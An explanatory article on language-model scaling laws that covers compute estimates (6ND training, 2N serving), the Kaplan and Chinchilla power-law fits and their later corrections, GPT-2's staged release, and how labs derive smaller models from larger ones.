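# Scaling laws and model release: why AI labs train very large models and publish smaller ones

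## How model size, data and computing cost are measured

A large language model is a computer program that takes a stretch of text and computes the probability that each entry in a fixed vocabulary comes next. ChatGPT, Claude and similar products write their answers by repeating this step, adding a word or part of a word each time. From 2017 onwards, researchers found that the error in these predictions falls in a regular way when developers enlarge the model, train it on more text and use more computing power. Scaling laws are the formulas they fitted to this pattern. An AI laboratory can use them to estimate the error of a very expensive model from the results of small, cheap ones.

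Training happens once, but the laboratory pays for computing again every time somebody uses the model, and that cost also grows with size. Most developers therefore offer several models at different prices. A common account holds that they keep the largest model to themselves and publish smaller ones derived from it, which fits some laboratories in some periods. A laboratory's reasons for training the largest model it can pay for, and for then selling a smaller one, depend on quantities that anyone can calculate with a few units and some multiplication.

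### Parameters, tokens and loss

A model's size is its number of parameters, written N. Parameters are the numbers that training adjusts and that stay fixed afterwards. Nearly all current language models are transformers, which pass text through a stack of layers. Each layer multiplies a list of numbers by large tables of parameters. *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues, 2020) gives a formula for transformers of the standard shape: N is about 12 × layers × width², where width is the length of the list that represents one piece of text. OpenAI's GPT-3, described in 2020, has 96 layers and a width of 12,288, so the formula gives 173.9 billion parameters.

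GPT-3 is usually said to have 175 billion parameters. This figure differs from N slightly because of rounding, but mostly because it includes the embedding table, which holds one list of numbers for each entry in the vocabulary. Kaplan and colleagues leave this table out of N, while many other researchers count it. The table makes up less than half a percent of GPT-3's parameters but about a third of those in the smallest model in the same family, which has 125 million, so the choice matters when fitting a curve to small models.

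Training data is measured in tokens, the entries in a model's vocabulary. A common word is usually one token, while a rare word is split into several. The web text that Kaplan and colleagues used contained 16.2 billion words, which their software split into 22.9 billion tokens, about 1.4 per word. D stands for the number of tokens used in training.

A model's loss is its average error in predicting each next token of a test text, so lower is better. The error for each token is the negative natural logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the token that actually came next. A probability of 1 in 20 gives an error of 3.0, and 1 in 10 gives 2.3. Loss also depends on how the text is split into tokens, so the losses of models with different vocabularies can't be compared directly.

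### Why training costs 6ND and serving costs 2N

Computing work is measured in FLOP, where one FLOP is one arithmetic operation on decimal numbers. To process one token, a model runs a forward pass, in which the token's numbers go through the layers and each parameter is used in one multiplication and one addition. A model with N parameters therefore uses 2N FLOP per token. Answering a user requires only forward passes, so serving one token also takes about 2N FLOP.

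Training adds a backward pass, which works out how a small change in each parameter would change the loss. How To Scale Your Model's *All the Transformer Math You Need to Know*, a chapter of an online textbook, derives its cost. For every table of parameters, the backward pass needs two multiplications as large as the one in the forward pass. One gives the correction for the parameters themselves, and the other carries the error signal back to the layer before. So the backward pass costs 4 FLOP per parameter and the whole training step 6. Over D tokens the total is

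C ≈ 6 × N × D

where C is the training compute. Kaplan and colleagues used this estimate in 2020, and Farhadi and Pratt (2026) were still teaching it in a university lecture in March 2026.

For GPT-3 the sum is 6 × 175 billion × 300 billion, or 3.15 × 10²³ FLOP. Brown, Mann and colleagues (2020), in *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners*, the paper that introduced the model, give 3.14 × 10²³, because they start from the unrounded 174.6 billion parameters. They trained eight sizes, all on 300 billion tokens. Four of the eight show how both costs follow size:

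| Model | Parameters | Training compute (FLOP) | Serving one token (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 Small | 125 million | 2.25 × 10²⁰ | 0.25 billion |
| GPT-3 XL | 1.3 billion | 2.38 × 10²¹ | 2.6 billion |
| GPT-3 13B | 13 billion | 2.31 × 10²² | 26 billion |
| GPT-3 175B | 175 billion | 3.14 × 10²³ | 350 billion |

Training a model with N parameters on D tokens takes about 6ND arithmetic operations, and running it takes about 2N per token. Serving therefore takes as much arithmetic as training once users have run 3D tokens through the model, regardless of its number of parameters. GPT-3 was trained on 300 billion tokens, so it reaches that point at 900 billion.

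The rule leaves out attention, the operation by which a transformer relates each token to the others in the text. Attention takes more computation as the text gets longer. By the textbook's estimate, it adds a share equal to the text length divided by eight times the width. For GPT-3, which handled 2,048 tokens at a time, that share is about 2 percent. At a width of around 8,000, attention takes more computation than everything else only when the text is longer than about 64,000 tokens. Erben, Negele and colleagues (2025) checked the rule on Meta's Llama 3.1 405B in *Training Compute Thresholds*, a study for the European Commission's Joint Research Centre. The rule gives 3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP, about 6 percent less than the 4.06 × 10²⁵ from a detailed count.

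A second way to estimate training compute is to multiply the number of chips by their peak speed, the duration of the run and the fraction of peak speed that the run achieved. Nvidia's H100 chip peaks at close to 10¹⁵ FLOP per second in the usual 16-bit format. Erben and colleagues put the achieved fraction at 20 to 60 percent, since chips spend much of their time waiting for data or for one another. At 40 percent, training GPT-3 would take 25 years on one H100 or nine days on a thousand, though OpenAI used an older chip. The two methods typically agree to within a factor of two. Developers often treat N and D as trade secrets, so outsiders tend to start from the chips when estimating a closed model's training compute.

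### Power laws

A power law relates two quantities through a fixed exponent. For loss and model size it reads

L = a / Nᵇ

where a and b are constants that researchers find by fitting the formula to measurements. Taking logarithms of both sides gives log L = log a − b × log N, the equation of a straight line with slope −b. On ordinary axes the same relation is a curve that drops steeply and then seems to go flat. On logarithmic axes, where each step along the axis multiplies the quantity by ten, it is a straight line, and a researcher can fit it to small models and extend it to a large one.

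In the fit by Kaplan and colleagues, b is about 0.076, so doubling the parameters multiplies the loss by 0.95 if data and training time are plentiful. A model with a loss of 3.00 would reach 2.85 after one doubling, 2.71 after two and 2.57 after three. Going from 1 billion parameters to 2 billion cuts the loss by the same 5 percent as going from 100 billion to 200 billion, though the second step takes a hundred times as much computation on the same data. Halving the loss takes about thirteen doublings, which makes the model about 9,000 times larger.

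The gains continue, but each takes far more computation than the last. Nobody can predict text perfectly, so the straight line must flatten before the loss reaches zero, as Kaplan and colleagues note. Later fits add a constant for the part of the loss that no model can remove.

The formula does not show how much a 5 percent fall in loss helps a user. Erben and colleagues find that compute correlates closely with loss but only weakly with scores averaged over many tasks, and that it does not reliably predict performance on any single task.

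### Active and total parameters

Everything so far concerns dense models, which use every parameter for every token. A mixture-of-experts model instead replaces one large block of parameters in each layer with many smaller blocks, called experts, and a small routing component picks a few experts for each token. The model's size can therefore be given as total parameters, all of which the developer must store, or as active parameters, which are the ones used for a given token. In 6ND and 2N, N counts only the active parameters.

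The Chinese company Moonshot AI trained Kimi K2, a model with 1 trillion total parameters and 32 billion active ones, on 15.5 trillion tokens (Kimi Team, 2025, *Kimi K2*). The formula puts its training compute at 6 × 32 billion × 15.5 trillion, or about 3.0 × 10²⁴ FLOP. That is nine and a half times GPT-3's training compute, but serving Kimi K2 takes less than a fifth as much arithmetic per token as serving GPT-3. Using total instead of active parameters would overstate both the training compute and the arithmetic per token by a factor of 31.

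Both figures have grown since. Yicai Global's *Moonshot AI Says Kimi K3 Is World's First Open-Source 3T-Class Model* reported in July 2026 that Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters, of which 104 billion are active, and that each token goes to 16 of its 896 experts. It has sixteen times as many total parameters as GPT-3 but fewer active ones. The total still matters to whoever runs the model, because all the experts have to be held in memory. At two bytes per parameter, Kimi K3 takes up 5.6 terabytes, the memory of about seventy H100s. "The largest model" can therefore mean the one with the most total parameters, the most active parameters or the most training compute, and these may be different models.

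### Pretraining and post-training

Developers train a model in two stages. In pretraining, which the classic scaling laws describe, the model learns to predict the next token across trillions of tokens of text. In post-training, developers adjust the same parameters, first using examples of good answers and then reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks and the training strengthens whatever led to success. Kimi K2's developers, for example, used this second stage to train it to use software tools and had it practise in real and simulated environments.

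Pretraining has usually taken most of the compute. Erben and colleagues estimate that post-training took roughly 20 percent of the compute for R1, a reasoning model by the Chinese company DeepSeek, and see this as a possible sign of change. Post-training usually doesn't change the number of parameters, so a developer can improve a model and give it a new name without making it larger. Moonshot describes Kimi K3.1 Pro, released in October 2026, on its Kimi site as a post-trained version of Kimi K3 with much more post-training compute.

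### Where a smaller model comes from

A small model published alongside a large one may have been trained independently of it. In the GPT-3 family, for example, Brown and colleagues trained each of the eight sizes from scratch. The smaller models are siblings of the 175-billion-parameter model and would have come out the same without it. Together, the seven smaller models took only about 14 percent as much compute as the largest.

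In distillation, a small "student" model learns from the outputs or output probabilities of a large "teacher", so it depends on the larger model. Under the rules for estimating compute, if a 175-billion-parameter teacher processes 300 billion tokens once and a 13-billion-parameter student trains on the results, the student's training takes 2.3 × 10²² FLOP. The teacher's forward passes take 1.05 × 10²³ FLOP, more than four times as much. Erben and colleagues recommend counting those forward passes towards the student's compute when the teacher stays fixed, but leaving out the compute used to train the teacher. The compute figure for a distilled model can therefore look modest even though the model could not exist without a much larger training run.

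A developer can also shrink a large model by removing whole layers or making them narrower, then training what remains until it recovers most of the lost accuracy. The resulting model keeps some of the large model's parameters and is often also trained to imitate its outputs. Cut-down and distilled models are derivatives in the strict sense because making either one requires a finished larger model, whereas a separately trained small model is not a derivative, even if it shares the larger model's family name and release date.

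Some products that look like lesser versions of a model are the same size as it. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026) presents the two as one underlying model. Fable, open to the general public, had safeguards that passed queries on some topics to a weaker model, while Mythos, with some of those safeguards lifted, went to a small group of security and infrastructure organisations. Price is also an unreliable guide to size. According to Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2* (2026), the November successors cost $40 per million tokens of output, or $80 in a "fast mode" that runs the same model up to two and a half times as quickly.

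## The first power laws and the case for very large models (2017–2021)

In 2017, a company could try to improve a translation or speech system by looking for a better design or by enlarging the model and its training data, but it could not predict how much either would help. Hestness, Narang and colleagues (2017) wrote in *Deep Learning Scaling is Predictable, Empirically* that progress through new designs often depends on "unreliable epiphany". Scaling looked more reliable, so they set out to measure how much it improved results.

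### What more data buys

The group, at the Chinese company Baidu, tested translation, language modelling, image classification and speech recognition. For each task they took a leading model and cut its training set into random portions, each about twice as large as the one before and the largest hundreds of times the size of the smallest. For every portion they searched for the model size with the lowest error on examples kept out of training. The experiments used about 50 years of graphics-processor time.

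On all four tasks the error fell as a power law in the amount of data, though at very different rates:

| Task | Exponent | Fall in error when the data double |
|---|---|---|
| Image classification | 0.309 | 19.3% |
| Speech recognition | 0.299 | 18.7% |
| Translation | 0.128 | 8.5% |
| Predicting the next character | 0.094 | 6.3% |
| Predicting the next word | 0.066 | 4.5% |

Most earlier theory had predicted exponents of 0.5 or 1, and Hestness and colleagues couldn't explain why the ones they measured were so much smaller. The exponent was smallest for language, where halving the error in predicting words takes about 36,000 times as much data, compared with about nine times as much for image classification.

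Better designs lowered the whole curve without making it steeper. Two different kinds of network for predicting words, both older than the transformer, had almost the same exponent. A laboratory could therefore compare designs on small data sets and expect the winner to stay ahead on large ones. It could also work out in advance how much data and computing a target accuracy would need. The power law did not hold with very little data, where the models did no better than guessing. The researchers also expected errors in the data and real ambiguity to stop the improvement eventually as data sets grew, although none of their four tasks had reached that point.

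They also found that the best model size for predicting words grew roughly as the 0.7 power of the amount of data. By that rule, a model ten times larger needs about 27 times as much text.

### Three laws and a joint formula

OpenAI's researchers came to the opposite view of how data and model size should grow. Kaplan and colleagues trained transformers with between 768 and 1.5 billion parameters on between 22 million and 23 billion tokens, taken from web pages that Reddit users had linked to. They also varied the models' shape, which hardly mattered. A very wide model with 6 layers came within 3 percent of the loss of a narrower one with 48 layers and a similar number of parameters. They could therefore describe a model by its size alone, and they fitted one law for each thing that might hold it back:

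- too few parameters: L = (8.8 × 10¹³ / N)⁰·⁰⁷⁶
- too few tokens: L = (5.4 × 10¹³ / D)⁰·⁰⁹⁵
- too little compute: L = (3.1 × 10⁸ / C)⁰·⁰⁵⁰

Here C is measured in petaflop/s-days, each equal to 8.64 × 10¹⁹ FLOP. The compute law applies when the developer splits the budget optimally between parameters and tokens. The large constants depend on the vocabulary and have no deeper meaning.

Each law holds only when nothing else is in short supply. For models short of both parameters and data, the researchers fitted a joint formula:

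L = [ (6.4 × 10¹³ / N)⁰·⁷⁴ + 1.8 × 10¹³ / D ]⁰·¹⁰³

With unlimited text, the term containing D vanishes and the formula depends only on the number of parameters. With 22 billion tokens, a model of 1.5 billion parameters should reach a loss of 2.31, against 2.25 with unlimited text. A model ten times larger should reach 2.09 on the same 22 billion tokens, against 1.89. The larger model is better either way, but the shortage of text raises its loss by about three times as much. To keep this increase negligible, data must grow as the 0.74 power of model size, so a model eight times larger needs about five times the text. Kaplan and colleagues noted that this contradicted the Baidu result, in which data had to grow faster than the model.

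Jonathan Rosenfeld and three co-authors published a similar joint formula for images and text in 2019. Rosenfeld's thesis, *Scaling Laws for Deep Learning* (2021), presents OpenAI's results as later confirming part of that work at much larger scale, but Kaplan and colleagues wrote that the 2019 paper appeared after they had finished their own work.

### Why the advice was to build larger and stop early

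Large models learn more from each token. In OpenAI's experiments, a very large model reached a given loss after training on almost a hundred times less text than the smallest model needed. But a large model uses more compute per token, so it isn't obvious which size is best for a fixed compute budget.

Kaplan and colleagues answered this with a formula for the loss during training:

L = (6.5 × 10¹³ / N)⁰·⁰⁷⁷ + (2,100 / S)⁰·⁷⁶

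S is the number of times training updates the parameters. The term with N is the loss the model would reach if training went on forever. The term with S is the extra loss from stopping after S updates.

If the budget and the number of tokens per update are fixed, doubling the parameters halves the number of updates. At the best size, a slightly larger model would gain exactly as much from its extra parameters as it lost through having fewer updates. Setting the derivative to zero shows that this happens when

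0.077 × (the term with N) = 0.76 × (the term with S)

The developer should therefore stop training while the loss is still about 10 percent above the level it would eventually reach. Kaplan and colleagues estimated that researchers usually trained to within about 2 percent of that level. Their recipe reaches the same loss with a model 2.7 times larger, but it uses 7.7 times fewer updates and 65 percent less compute.

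The same condition determines how the model should grow with the budget. The extra loss from stopping falls very quickly as updates are added, so a larger model needs hardly any more updates. It can use more tokens per update, though, because larger batches of text remain efficient as the loss falls. As the budget C grows, the number of parameters should grow as C⁰·⁷³, the tokens per update as C⁰·²⁴ and the number of updates as C⁰·⁰³. These exponents add up to 1 because compute is proportional to the product of the three quantities. The 0.73 comes from the best model found at each budget, while the formulas alone give 0.71. With ten times the compute, a developer should build a model 5.4 times larger and train it on only 1.9 times as many tokens.

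A model between 0.6 and 2.2 times the best size reaches the same loss with at most 20 percent more training compute. Kaplan and colleagues remarked that choosing a smaller model reduces the compute needed for inference. At 0.6 times the best size, serving each token takes 40 percent less arithmetic. That is a good trade for a developer with many users, but the main recommendation counted only training compute.

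The researchers also pointed out a contradiction in their laws. If data grow so slowly, the compute law eventually predicts a lower loss than the data law allows. The two predictions meet at around 10,000 petaflop/s-days, a trillion parameters, a trillion tokens and a loss of 1.7, though the researchers thought these figures could be off by a factor of ten either way. They expected the laws to fail there or earlier. The exponent of 0.73 failed first, when researchers at DeepMind found in 2022 that it put too much of the budget into parameters and too little into text.

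### What ten times the compute buys

With an exponent of 0.05, ten times the compute multiplies the loss by 10⁻⁰·⁰⁵, or 0.89, so the loss falls by about 11 percent. A loss of 3.00 would fall to 2.67 with ten times the compute, 2.38 with a hundred times, and 2.12 with a thousand times.

A small fall in loss is a larger improvement than it looks, because loss is measured on a logarithmic scale. Going from 3.00 to 2.67 means that the model gives the correct next token about 1.4 times as much probability on average. Over a passage of 100 tokens these factors multiply, making the whole passage more than 100 trillion times as probable. Part of the loss also cannot be removed. If that part were 1.7, as the crossing of the two laws might suggest, a fall from 2.30 to 2.05 would remove 11 percent of the total loss but more than 40 percent of the removable loss. Kaplan and colleagues added that a smooth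 fall in loss may hide sudden changes in what a model can do.

The predictability of the gain probably mattered more to whoever had to approve the spending. A new design might fail after months of work, whereas the power law had held over many orders of magnitude and cheap runs could check it. According to the list of contributions in the GPT-3 paper, Kaplan and McCandlish at OpenAI first predicted that a giant language model would keep improving, then used scaling laws to help decide on its size and data. At a workshop described in *Understanding the Capabilities, Limitations, and Societal Impact of Large Language Models* (2021), one participant said the growth of abilities with scale "feels like a law of physics or thermodynamics".

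The comparison with the gas laws makes the scaling laws seem somewhat better founded than they were. Physicists can derive the behaviour of a gas from the motion of its molecules, but Kaplan and colleagues had no theory to explain their fits, and they warned that this made it hard to know when to trust them.

### GPT-3 as a test

GPT-3 was more than a hundred times larger than the largest model used to fit the scaling laws. Brown and colleagues followed the advice to train big models on relatively little text, and gave GPT-3 fewer than two tokens per parameter. Taken literally, the fitted formula implied an even larger model for the same compute, with 300 to 500 billion parameters. The loss stayed close to the predicted line over another hundredfold increase in compute, though it may have bent slightly at the end.

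This was good evidence that larger runs would keep lowering the loss, but weaker evidence for the recommended split between parameters and text. All eight models in the series were trained on the same amount of text, so the comparison couldn't show whether a smaller model trained on much more text would have done as well at the same cost.

The researchers also tested the models with a few dozen solved examples in the prompt and no further training for the task. The scores below are percentages. SuperGLUE is a collection of language-understanding tasks. ANLI tests whether a model can tell if one statement follows from another, and a random guess has a one-in-three chance of being correct.

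| Parameters | SuperGLUE average | Two-digit addition | ANLI, first round |
|---|---|---|---|
| 125 million | 50.2 | 2.0 | 32.1 |
| 350 million | 56.2 | 4.1 | 32.5 |
| 760 million | 56.8 | 3.5 | 30.9 |
| 1.3 billion | 60.0 | 4.5 | 32.5 |
| 2.7 billion | 64.3 | 8.9 | 33.5 |
| 6.7 billion | 63.6 | 11.9 | 33.1 |
| 13 billion | 66.9 | 55.5 | 33.3 |
| 175 billion | 73.2 | 100.0 | 36.8 |

SuperGLUE scores rose fairly steadily with model size but stayed below 89, the average of the best model trained specifically for those tasks. Accuracy on addition was very low below 13 billion parameters and perfect at 175 billion. On ANLI, even the largest model did little better than guessing. A developer could not have predicted these differences from the loss curve alone.

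Before GPT-3, some researchers had argued that building ever larger models was the wrong approach. They pointed to LAMBADA, a test in which a model guesses the last word of a passage, where doubling model size had recently raised the score by only 1.5 points. GPT-3 raised the record from 68 percent to 76 percent without examples in the prompt, and to 86 percent with them.

Brown and colleagues acknowledged that models of this size were "expensive and inconvenient" to run, even if the electricity for 100 pages of output cost only a few cents. They suggested training a single very large model and distilling it into cheaper ones for particular uses. Nobody had yet tried distilling a model with hundreds of billions of parameters.

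OpenAI doesn't seem to have waited for that before selling access to GPT-3. In June 2020 the company opened an online interface through which approved customers could send text to its models and pay by the token. It eventually offered four models, called Ada, Babbage, Curie and Davinci, but did not state their sizes or let customers download them. In 2021 Leo Gao of the research group EleutherAI compared their test scores with the published GPT-3 scores and matched them to the versions with 350 million, 1.3 billion, 6.7 billion and 175 billion parameters. If he was right, OpenAI was selling access to its largest GPT-3 model and three smaller ones.

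### The staged release of GPT-2

A year earlier, OpenAI had withheld its largest model and published smaller ones. GPT-2 came in four sizes, the largest with 1.5 billion parameters. In February 2019 the company released only the smallest, with 124 million (117 million by its first count), and withheld the training data and training code. In *Better language models and their implications* (2019), OpenAI said it was concerned that people would use such models "to generate deceptive, biased, or abusive language at scale". Its examples included fake news, impersonation and spam. It did not give the cost of running the model as a reason. OpenAI called the decision an experiment and said it wasn't sure it was right. It admitted that other researchers could reproduce the model, but hoped to give them time to discuss the consequences first.

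The decision was controversial. A day later, the teaching group fast.ai published *Some thoughts on zero-day threats in AI, and OpenAI's GPT-2* (2019). Its author didn't claim to know the right answer, but argued for releasing the full model because that side had received too little careful thought. Others argued that people had lived with forgery tools such as Photoshop for years. The Gradient's *OpenAI Shouldn't Release Their Full Language Model* replied that faking had never been so easy and that people had never depended so much on social media for the truth.

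OpenAI released the 355-million-parameter version in May and the 774-million-parameter version in August, while partner organisations studied the larger models privately. By August, OpenAI had spoken with more than five groups that had replicated GPT-2. None had published a full-size model, and some developers of similar systems had also decided to hold back their largest versions. Researchers at Cornell found that 72 percent of readers in one group judged GPT-2 articles credible, compared with 83 percent for real New York Times articles, though a person had selected the better GPT-2 texts.

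OpenAI released the full model in November. It reported that readers gave the model's texts an average credibility of 6.91 out of 10, compared with 6.72 for the 774-million-parameter version and 6.07 for the 355-million one. The small increase over the 774-million version made the company more comfortable about publishing. Others had already released larger language models, and OpenAI said it was completing its plan partly to give the field an example of a full staged release. OpenAI's detector caught about 95 percent of the largest model's texts, which the company considered too few for use without other checks. Researchers at the Middlebury Institute had shown that extremists could adapt GPT-2 to write propaganda, but OpenAI had found "no strong evidence of misuse so far".

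It came to favour releasing models in stages and sharing them early with selected partners. *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (2023) notes that some people still recommended staged release four years later, but that it works only if the developer can keep the model from leaking. Stability AI's image generator Stable Diffusion leaked in 2022, 12 days after the company first offered it online.

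It is harder to say whether the nine months of caution prevented any harm. OpenAI's staff kept monitoring forums where people discuss disinformation and malware. Brown and colleagues reported in 2020 that talk of misusing GPT-2 had followed the press coverage and had led to no successful misuse that they could find. The professional threat analysts they consulted offered a simpler explanation for this than OpenAI's caution, saying that language models were not yet clearly better than existing ways of producing text and were hard to control.

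## Chinchilla's correction and later tests of the laws (2022–2026)

By early 2022, developers had built models much larger than GPT-3 without training them on more text. Gopher, from Google's DeepMind laboratory, had 280 billion parameters, and Megatron-Turing NLG, from Microsoft and Nvidia, had 530 billion, but neither was trained on more than 300 billion tokens. This matched Kaplan and colleagues' advice to use most of any extra compute to add parameters.

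Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues at DeepMind then tested that advice in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (2022). They trained more than 400 models, ranging from 70 million to 16 billion parameters, on 5 billion to 500 billion tokens. They concluded that the largest models of the day were far too big for the compute used to train them.

### Three estimates of the best size

The researchers began with training curves, which show how a model's loss falls as it trains on more text. They trained models of various sizes, four times per size, with training lengths that differed by up to a factor of 16. At each of 1,500 amounts of compute, they found the run with the lowest loss and noted its number of parameters. By this method, the best number of parameters grew in proportion to C⁰·⁵⁰, where C is compute.

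Next they fixed the compute and varied the model size. For each of nine budgets, from 6 × 10¹⁸ to 3 × 10²¹ FLOP, they trained models of many sizes, each using the full budget. The final loss was lowest at an intermediate size, because the smallest models had too few parameters and the largest were trained on too little text. The researchers fitted a parabola to the losses at each budget and took its lowest point as the best size. The best size grew as C⁰·⁴⁹, where C is compute.

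Finally, they fitted one formula to the final losses of all these runs:

L = E + A / N^α + B / D^β

E is the part of the loss that no model can remove. The term with N is the extra loss from limited parameters, and the term with D is the extra loss from limited text. The published constants were E = 1.69, A = 406.4, B = 410.7, α = 0.34 and β = 0.28. The best model size under this formula grows as C⁰·⁴⁶.

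Kaplan and colleagues had put the exponent at 0.73. With an exponent of 0.50, a developer with ten times the compute should multiply both parameters and tokens by 3.2. For Gopher's compute budget of 5.76 × 10²³ FLOP, the estimated optimal model size was 67 billion parameters using the training curves and 40 billion using the formula.

### Deriving the optimum

The formula leads to the best size in a few steps. Since C = 6ND, a developer who chooses N can afford D = C / 6N tokens. Putting this into the formula leaves N as the only unknown:

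L = E + A / N^α + B × (6N / C)^β

A larger N shrinks the middle term and raises the last one. The loss is lowest where the derivative is zero, which happens when

α × A / N^α = β × B / D^β

At this point, adding 1 percent to the parameters lowers the loss by exactly as much as the matching cut in tokens raises it. Solving for N and D gives

N = G × (C / 6)^a and D = (1 / G) × (C / 6)^b

where a = β / (α + β), b = α / (α + β) and G = (αA / βB)^(1 / (α + β)). The constant E has dropped out, so the part of the loss that nobody can remove has no effect on how to split the budget. If α and β are equal, both exponents are one half, and parameters and tokens grow at the same rate.

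### An error in the published constants

The three methods disagreed more than they should have, and two years later a group at the research institute Epoch AI found out why. Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024), in *Chinchilla Scaling*, did not have the original measurements, so they reconstructed 240 of them from the positions and colours of the dots in a published chart. When they fitted the formula to these points, they got different constants:

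| | E | A | α | B | β | Best size for Gopher's budget |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepMind, before rounding | 1.6934 | 406.4 | 0.3392 | 410.7 | 0.2849 | 40 billion |
| Besiroglu and colleagues | 1.8172 | 482.01 | 0.3478 | 2,085.43 | 0.3658 | 72 billion |

The DeepMind researchers confirmed that the main cause was averaging the fitting errors over all the runs instead of adding them up, which made their software stop before it reached the best fit. Rounding β from 0.2849 to 0.28 added to the error by making the term for limited text about 13 percent too large at 100 billion tokens.

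The same fault explains why the paper gave an implausibly narrow range for the exponent a, from 0.454 to 0.455. Besiroglu and colleagues calculated that such precision would take about 600,000 training runs. Their own estimate of a is 0.513, with a standard error of 0.018.

The published constants implied training on about 70 tokens per parameter. The corrected ones imply about 20, which agrees with DeepMind's other methods, the training curves and the valleys. The mistake affected only one method, and correcting it strengthened the main result. Some of the constants remain very uncertain, though. The standard error of B is 1,293, more than half of B.

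### Chinchilla against Gopher

To test the prediction, Hoffmann and colleagues trained a model called Chinchilla with roughly the same compute as Gopher. It had 70 billion parameters, a quarter of Gopher's number, and trained on 1.4 trillion tokens, more than four times as many. Its scores, in percent, were equal or better on every test below:

| Test | Gopher | Chinchilla |
|---|---|---|
| MMLU (exam questions in 57 subjects) | 60.0 | 67.6 |
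| BIG-bench (62 varied tasks) | 54.4 | 65.1 |
| RACE-h (reading comprehension) | 71.6 | 82.3 |
| Natural Questions (facts from memory, five examples given) | 24.5 | 31.5 |
| LAMBADA (last word of a passage) | 74.5 | 77.4 |
| HellaSwag (everyday situations) | 79.2 | 80.8 |
| PIQA (physical common sense) | 81.8 | 81.8 |

On MMLU, Chinchilla beat Gopher in 51 of the 57 subjects and did worse in four, among them college mathematics and formal logic. Its average score already exceeded the 63.4 percent that a panel of forecasters had expected the best model to reach by June 2023. Chinchilla also outperformed the 530-billion-parameter Megatron-Turing NLG on most of the tests they shared.

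Under the corrected constants, Chinchilla's predicted improvement over Gopher comes from training on more text. Gopher's limited size adds 0.05 to its predicted loss and its limited text adds 0.13, while for Chinchilla each adds about 0.08. The total predicted loss falls only from 2.00 to 1.97, which seems small next to Chinchilla's gain of 7.6 points on MMLU.

Part of that gain probably had other causes. Chinchilla was trained with a newer algorithm, AdamW, which the researchers had found lowered the loss and improved scores, and on a slightly different mix of the same text sources. Training on four times as much text also made it more likely that some test passages were in Chinchilla's training data. Hoffmann and colleagues therefore put less weight on tests that measure only how well a model predicts text. They also acknowledged that they had just two comparable runs at this scale and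 none in between. Even so, Chinchilla could hardly have done this well at a quarter of Gopher's size if Gopher's split between parameters and text had been close to optimal.

### Twenty tokens per parameter

Developers turned the result into a rule of thumb of 20 training tokens per parameter. A model with N parameters then trains on D = 20N tokens, which takes C = 6 × N × 20N = 120N² FLOP. The best size for a compute budget C is therefore the square root of C / 120. For GPT-3's budget of 3.14 × 10²³ FLOP, this gives 51 billion parameters and 1 trillion tokens, whereas OpenAI chose 175 billion parameters and 300 billion tokens.

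The rule gives the sizes below, and the corrected formula gives the losses:

| Training compute (FLOP) | Parameters | Tokens | Serving one token (FLOP) | Predicted loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10²² | 9.1 billion | 183 billion | 18 billion | 2.14 |
| 10²⁴ | 91 billion | 1.8 trillion | 183 billion | 1.96 |
| 10²⁶ | 913 billion | 18 trillion | 1.8 trillion | 1.88 |

Increasing training compute from 10²⁴ to 10²⁶ FLOP removes more than half of the loss that training can remove, but it also makes the model ten times as large, so generating each token takes ten times as much arithmetic.

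Chinchilla lowered the best model size for a given training budget, by a factor of four in Gopher's case. It is often remembered as the result that ended the race for size, but the best size still grows with the square root of the budget. According to Hoffmann and colleagues, a model with Gopher's 280 billion parameters is the best choice at about 17 times Gopher's budget, and one with a trillion parameters at about 220 times. A laboratory that follows the rule as it raises its training budget will therefore produce models that cost more and more to serve.

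The last row of the table is an extrapolation far beyond the training runs used to fit the formula. Hoffmann and colleagues saw signs that the best model size grows a little more slowly at high compute budgets than a power law predicts. They also noted that the largest models would need far more text than anyone was then using.

### Why OpenAI and DeepMind disagreed

Hoffmann and colleagues thought Kaplan and colleagues had favoured such large models because of how they set the learning rate, which controls how far each update moves the parameters. Developers usually lower this rate as a run nears its end, but Kaplan and colleagues had used one long schedule for every run. A run that stopped early therefore missed this final phase and looked worse than it should have.

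The explanation was plausible, but it turned out to be mostly wrong. Porian, Wortsman and colleagues (2024), in *Resolving Discrepancies in Compute-Optimal Scaling of Language Models*, analysed more than 900 training runs of models with 5 million to 901 million parameters. They first copied OpenAI's main settings and then changed them one after another. The exponent for model size fell at each step:

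| Change | Exponent |
|---|---|
| OpenAI's settings | 0.84–0.86 |
| Counting the computation in the model's last layer | 0.70–0.71 |
| Shortening the warm-up | 0.60 |
| Tuning batch size, learning rate and optimizer for each model size | 0.50–0.52 |

The starting value is close to the 0.88 that Kaplan and colleagues measured before a correction for batch size lowered it to 0.73. OpenAI's count of compute had left out the last layer, which turns the model's internal numbers into a probability for every entry in the vocabulary. Leaving it out understates the compute of the largest models by about 10 percent and that of the smallest by about 90 percent.

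The warm-up is the opening phase of a training run, in which the learning rate rises gradually. OpenAI's warm-up lasted about 1.6 billion tokens, more than the best total length for many small models, so these models needed extra text to finish it. And with OpenAI's fixed batch size, the best small runs made only a few hundred updates, which was probably too few.

When Porian and colleagues also matched the learning-rate schedule to each run, the exponent fell only from 0.60 to 0.57. They reached DeepMind's value without lowering the learning rate during training.

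All three faults were worst for the smallest models, so they tilted the fitted line modestly at its lower end. Extending the line to GPT-3's compute budget magnified this error and gave a model size several times too large. OpenAI's measurements of how loss falls with scale held up much better than its advice on how to divide the compute budget.

### Later tests of the rule

Schaeffer, Levi and colleagues (2025) checked whether the rule depended on details that DeepMind might have got wrong. In *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling*, they noticed that the parameter counts in DeepMind's tables differed by up to 15.2 percent from those they calculated from the models' dimensions. Refitting the formula with either set of counts still gave about 20 tokens per parameter. They then introduced larger errors on purpose. Changing every count by the same percentage gave a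 different best ratio, but one that was still constant across budgets. Adding the same number to every count made the ratio rise or fall with the budget. This fits the account of Porian and colleagues, since leaving out a layer subtracts a much larger share from a small model than from a large one.

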